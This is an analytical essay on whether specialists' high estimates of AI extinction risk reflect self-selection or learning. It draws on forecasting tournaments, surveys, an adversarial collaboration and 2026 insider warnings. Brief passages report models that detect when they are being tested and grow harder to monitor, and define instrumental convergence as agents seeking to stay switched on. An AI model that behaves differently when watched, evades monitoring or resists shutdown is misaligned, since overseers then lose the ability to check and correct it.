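The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-run questions, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

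| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This supports the view that superforecasters knew too little about AI, but the four outcomes are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts'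 better results on AI may partly reflect a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field.

Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, as Karger had expected. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their short-run forecasts hardly differed, so nobody could tell from the short-run results which group was right about the risk.

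The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the answer could be evidence of which group better understood the pace of AI development. Humanity's survival until 2030 will provide almost no evidence about who was right on extinction, because AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by then at only 0.02%, and superforecasters at 0.0001%.

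## Were the specialists worried before they studied the risk?

Some specialists were worried before they studied the risk, but surveys of specialists have recorded only their current estimates, so the proportion is unknown. The critique is strongest for people who work on AI safety or extinction risk, because nobody can identify the people who would have become safety specialists if they had been more worried. By contrast, AI Impacts can at least try to reach the researchers who did not answer its survey emails.

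### What the specialists estimate

In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This covers more than extinction. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. One respondent answered 2% and another 96%.

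The survey of a similar group that Scott Alexander described had a median of only 10%, even though its question also counted harm from people misusing AI. Who replied may explain part of the difference. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in the May 2021 survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with one of 43 in the other survey, and those five had a median of 70%. But excluding those five and everyone who named no employer still leaves a May 2021 median of 26%. The answer format may also have contributed, because the other survey offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal.

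More recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before the summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts surveys.

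Forum users objected that hardly anyone who doubts the danger becomes an AI safety leader. One added that people with long timelines are left out in the same way, since those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a century away have little reason to work on its risks now. People who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. Nearly three-quarters of the attendees gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so a shortage of people with long timelines probably explains only a little of the 25%.

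Another critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the complaint about invitations.

### Selection versus learning

There are two simple explanations for the specialists' high estimates. The selection explanation is that they were already worried about the risk and studied it for that reason. The learning explanation is that they started with ordinary views and became worried because of what they found out. Both predict that people who know more about AI safety will be more worried, so we can't use that correlation to decide between them.

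Suppose that 50 of 200 AI researchers know the safety literature, and that 30 of those 50 are worried, compared with 30 of the other 150. Learning could produce these numbers if 40 of the 200 were worried at the start, including 10 of the future readers, and the literature then convinced 20 more readers. Selection could produce the same numbers if 60 were worried at the start, 30 of them read the literature along with 20 unworried researchers, and nobody changed their mind. Only a survey taken before anyone had read the literature would distinguish the two, because it would show 40 worried researchers in the first case and 60 in the second.

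Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, has this problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

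Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. A proponent of the selection critique would reply that worried people look up the literature and learn its vocabulary, while researchers who find the subject silly never read enough to learn it. The correlation between familiarity and worry is also small, and much of it could come from the roughly ten safety researchers among the respondents, who knew the terms well and were much more worried than everyone else.

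In the same data, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced machine learning topic, were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one for instrumental convergence. If unfamiliarity with safety research explains scepticism, a sceptic could just as fairly say that unfamiliarity with machine learning explains worry.

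### Following people over time

Changes in people's estimates as they learn are more informative. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and 11 were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

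Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap between the groups to about 20 percentage points. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

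This counts against the simplest version of the learning explanation, in which anyone who studies the arguments properly becomes worried. The sceptics had studied them for two working weeks and could summarise them well. Their familiarity with the case for concern also limits how much Field's explanation can account for.

The two groups agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. They differed over the pace, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median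 sceptic by 2450.

The two groups also reasoned differently. The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. This suggests a mixture of selection and learning. People who trust long chains of argument may enter AI safety with no particular fear and then find its arguments convincing. Their worry would be a sincere response to those arguments, but the field would still have selected for people likely to be convinced.

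The collaboration can't show how the concerned experts first formed their views, because the institute recruited both groups for disagreeing strongly. Any sceptics the arguments could easily persuade might have changed their minds years earlier.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* included people new to the subject. It surveyed the audience at a talk and moderated discussion at Harvard in March 2026 with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wrote the paper with the moderator, who put counterarguments to him at the event. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

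Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. So about an hour of argument can make newcomers more worried, at least that same evening. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

Before the event, however, attendees who had heard little about the risk gave estimates similar to those of attendees who had heard a great deal. People in this audience therefore did not need to know much about the arguments to be worried enough to give high estimates. The same may be true of people who choose a career in AI safety, but choosing a career takes more thought than choosing an evening lecture.

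The audience's initial median of about 50% is not comparable with the AI researchers' 5%. Attendees chose to come, they were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and five of the seven ranges they could choose from were above 20%.

Field ran a similar test on experts, who each read one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed their views by a statistically significant amount. But only 87 people continued past the reading, around 20 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

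A better test would be to ask several thousand computer science students for their estimates, then ask them again ten years later, when some had gone into AI safety. If those who went into the field had started out no more worried than their classmates, selection on worry would be a poor explanation for their later estimates.

### Selection towards optimism

AI researchers are self-selected too. People usually choose a field because they find it promising, and someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone may decline to help build it. The Harvard paper mentions career selection as one reason AI researchers' estimates might be too low.

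The correction formula also applies here. Suppose that, among people who considered a career in AI, those who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome were half as likely as the others to enter the field. The response ratio k is then 0.5, and the 57.8% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey corresponds to 73% of everyone who considered the career.

That ratio is invented, and even its direction is uncertain. People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to work on it than people who expect it to change very little, and perhaps also more reason to fear it. In Field's survey, 36% of industry respondents wanted AGI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of the whole sample. This is consistent with optimists being more likely to join the industry, but the survey had only 18 industry respondents.

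### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote two colleagues who agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, said more senior employees are generally more concerned.

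All three chose to work for a company that builds AI, which would seem to make their warnings more credible if such companies attract optimists. But worry can also be a reason to join Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 over concerns that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, Fortune (2024) reported. Coxon moved from OpenAI because Anthropic was known for its safety work, according to To Vima. He said in his resignation post that worried researchers stay at AI companies because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

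Marks's remark about seniority can also be read in two ways. Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen more, including unreleased models, or because the founders' concerns attracted the people who joined earliest. AI Impacts found little difference in concern by seniority among published AI researchers in general.

Coxon seems to have been both selected and persuaded. He was concerned enough about safety to change employers, and he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that models that can detect when they are being tested had since gone from science fiction to part of his daily work. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to compete grew. He left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

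Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, is a clearer example of someone who became worried through learning. When he left Google in 2023, he said he no longer thought general AI was decades away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He had spent most of his career advancing the technology, so fear of it can hardly have drawn him to the field. But cases like his are a biased sample of changes of mind, because a researcher who gradually stops worrying has no reason to resign and rarely makes the news.

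The insiders who speak publicly are also self-selected. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nobody has counted how many saw the letter and disagreed. Employees who think the danger is negligible have little reason to speak publicly, which by itself would make public statements more alarming than opinion inside the companies. But worried employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, and Coxon said that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. The sizes of these opposing effects are unknown.

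Outsiders were less convinced. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guessed that the leaders of AI companies and many of their employees share a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, the companies select for people who believe AI will be enormously powerful, and that belief leads to both their hopes and their fears. But he offers no evidence about what the employees believed before they joined.

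### What a count of worried specialists adds

Self-selection makes the number of worried specialists weaker evidence of how large the danger is. But even if every specialist had been worried from the start, critics would still have to answer their arguments.

If AI safety attracts people who are already worried, an unworried specialist is stronger evidence about the risk than a worried one. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. You expect 95% of safety specialists to be worried if it is, and 85% to be worried even if it isn't, because of who enters the field. Learning that a randomly chosen specialist is worried should then raise your estimate only to about 11%, while learning that the specialist isn't worried should lower it to under 4%.

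Now suppose an employer had assigned someone to study the risk, and you expected that person to end up worried 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. If they did end up worried, your probability that the danger is real should rise from 10% to 25%.

Specialists who influence one another, even for good reasons, provide less evidence than the same number who reached their estimates separately. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people who see many others endorse a belief stop relying on their own judgement and copy the group. The adversarial collaboration found a milder form of dependence on both sides. One of the most informative signals for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The institute thought the most likely reason was sensible, since a trusted peer's change of mind suggests surprising new information.
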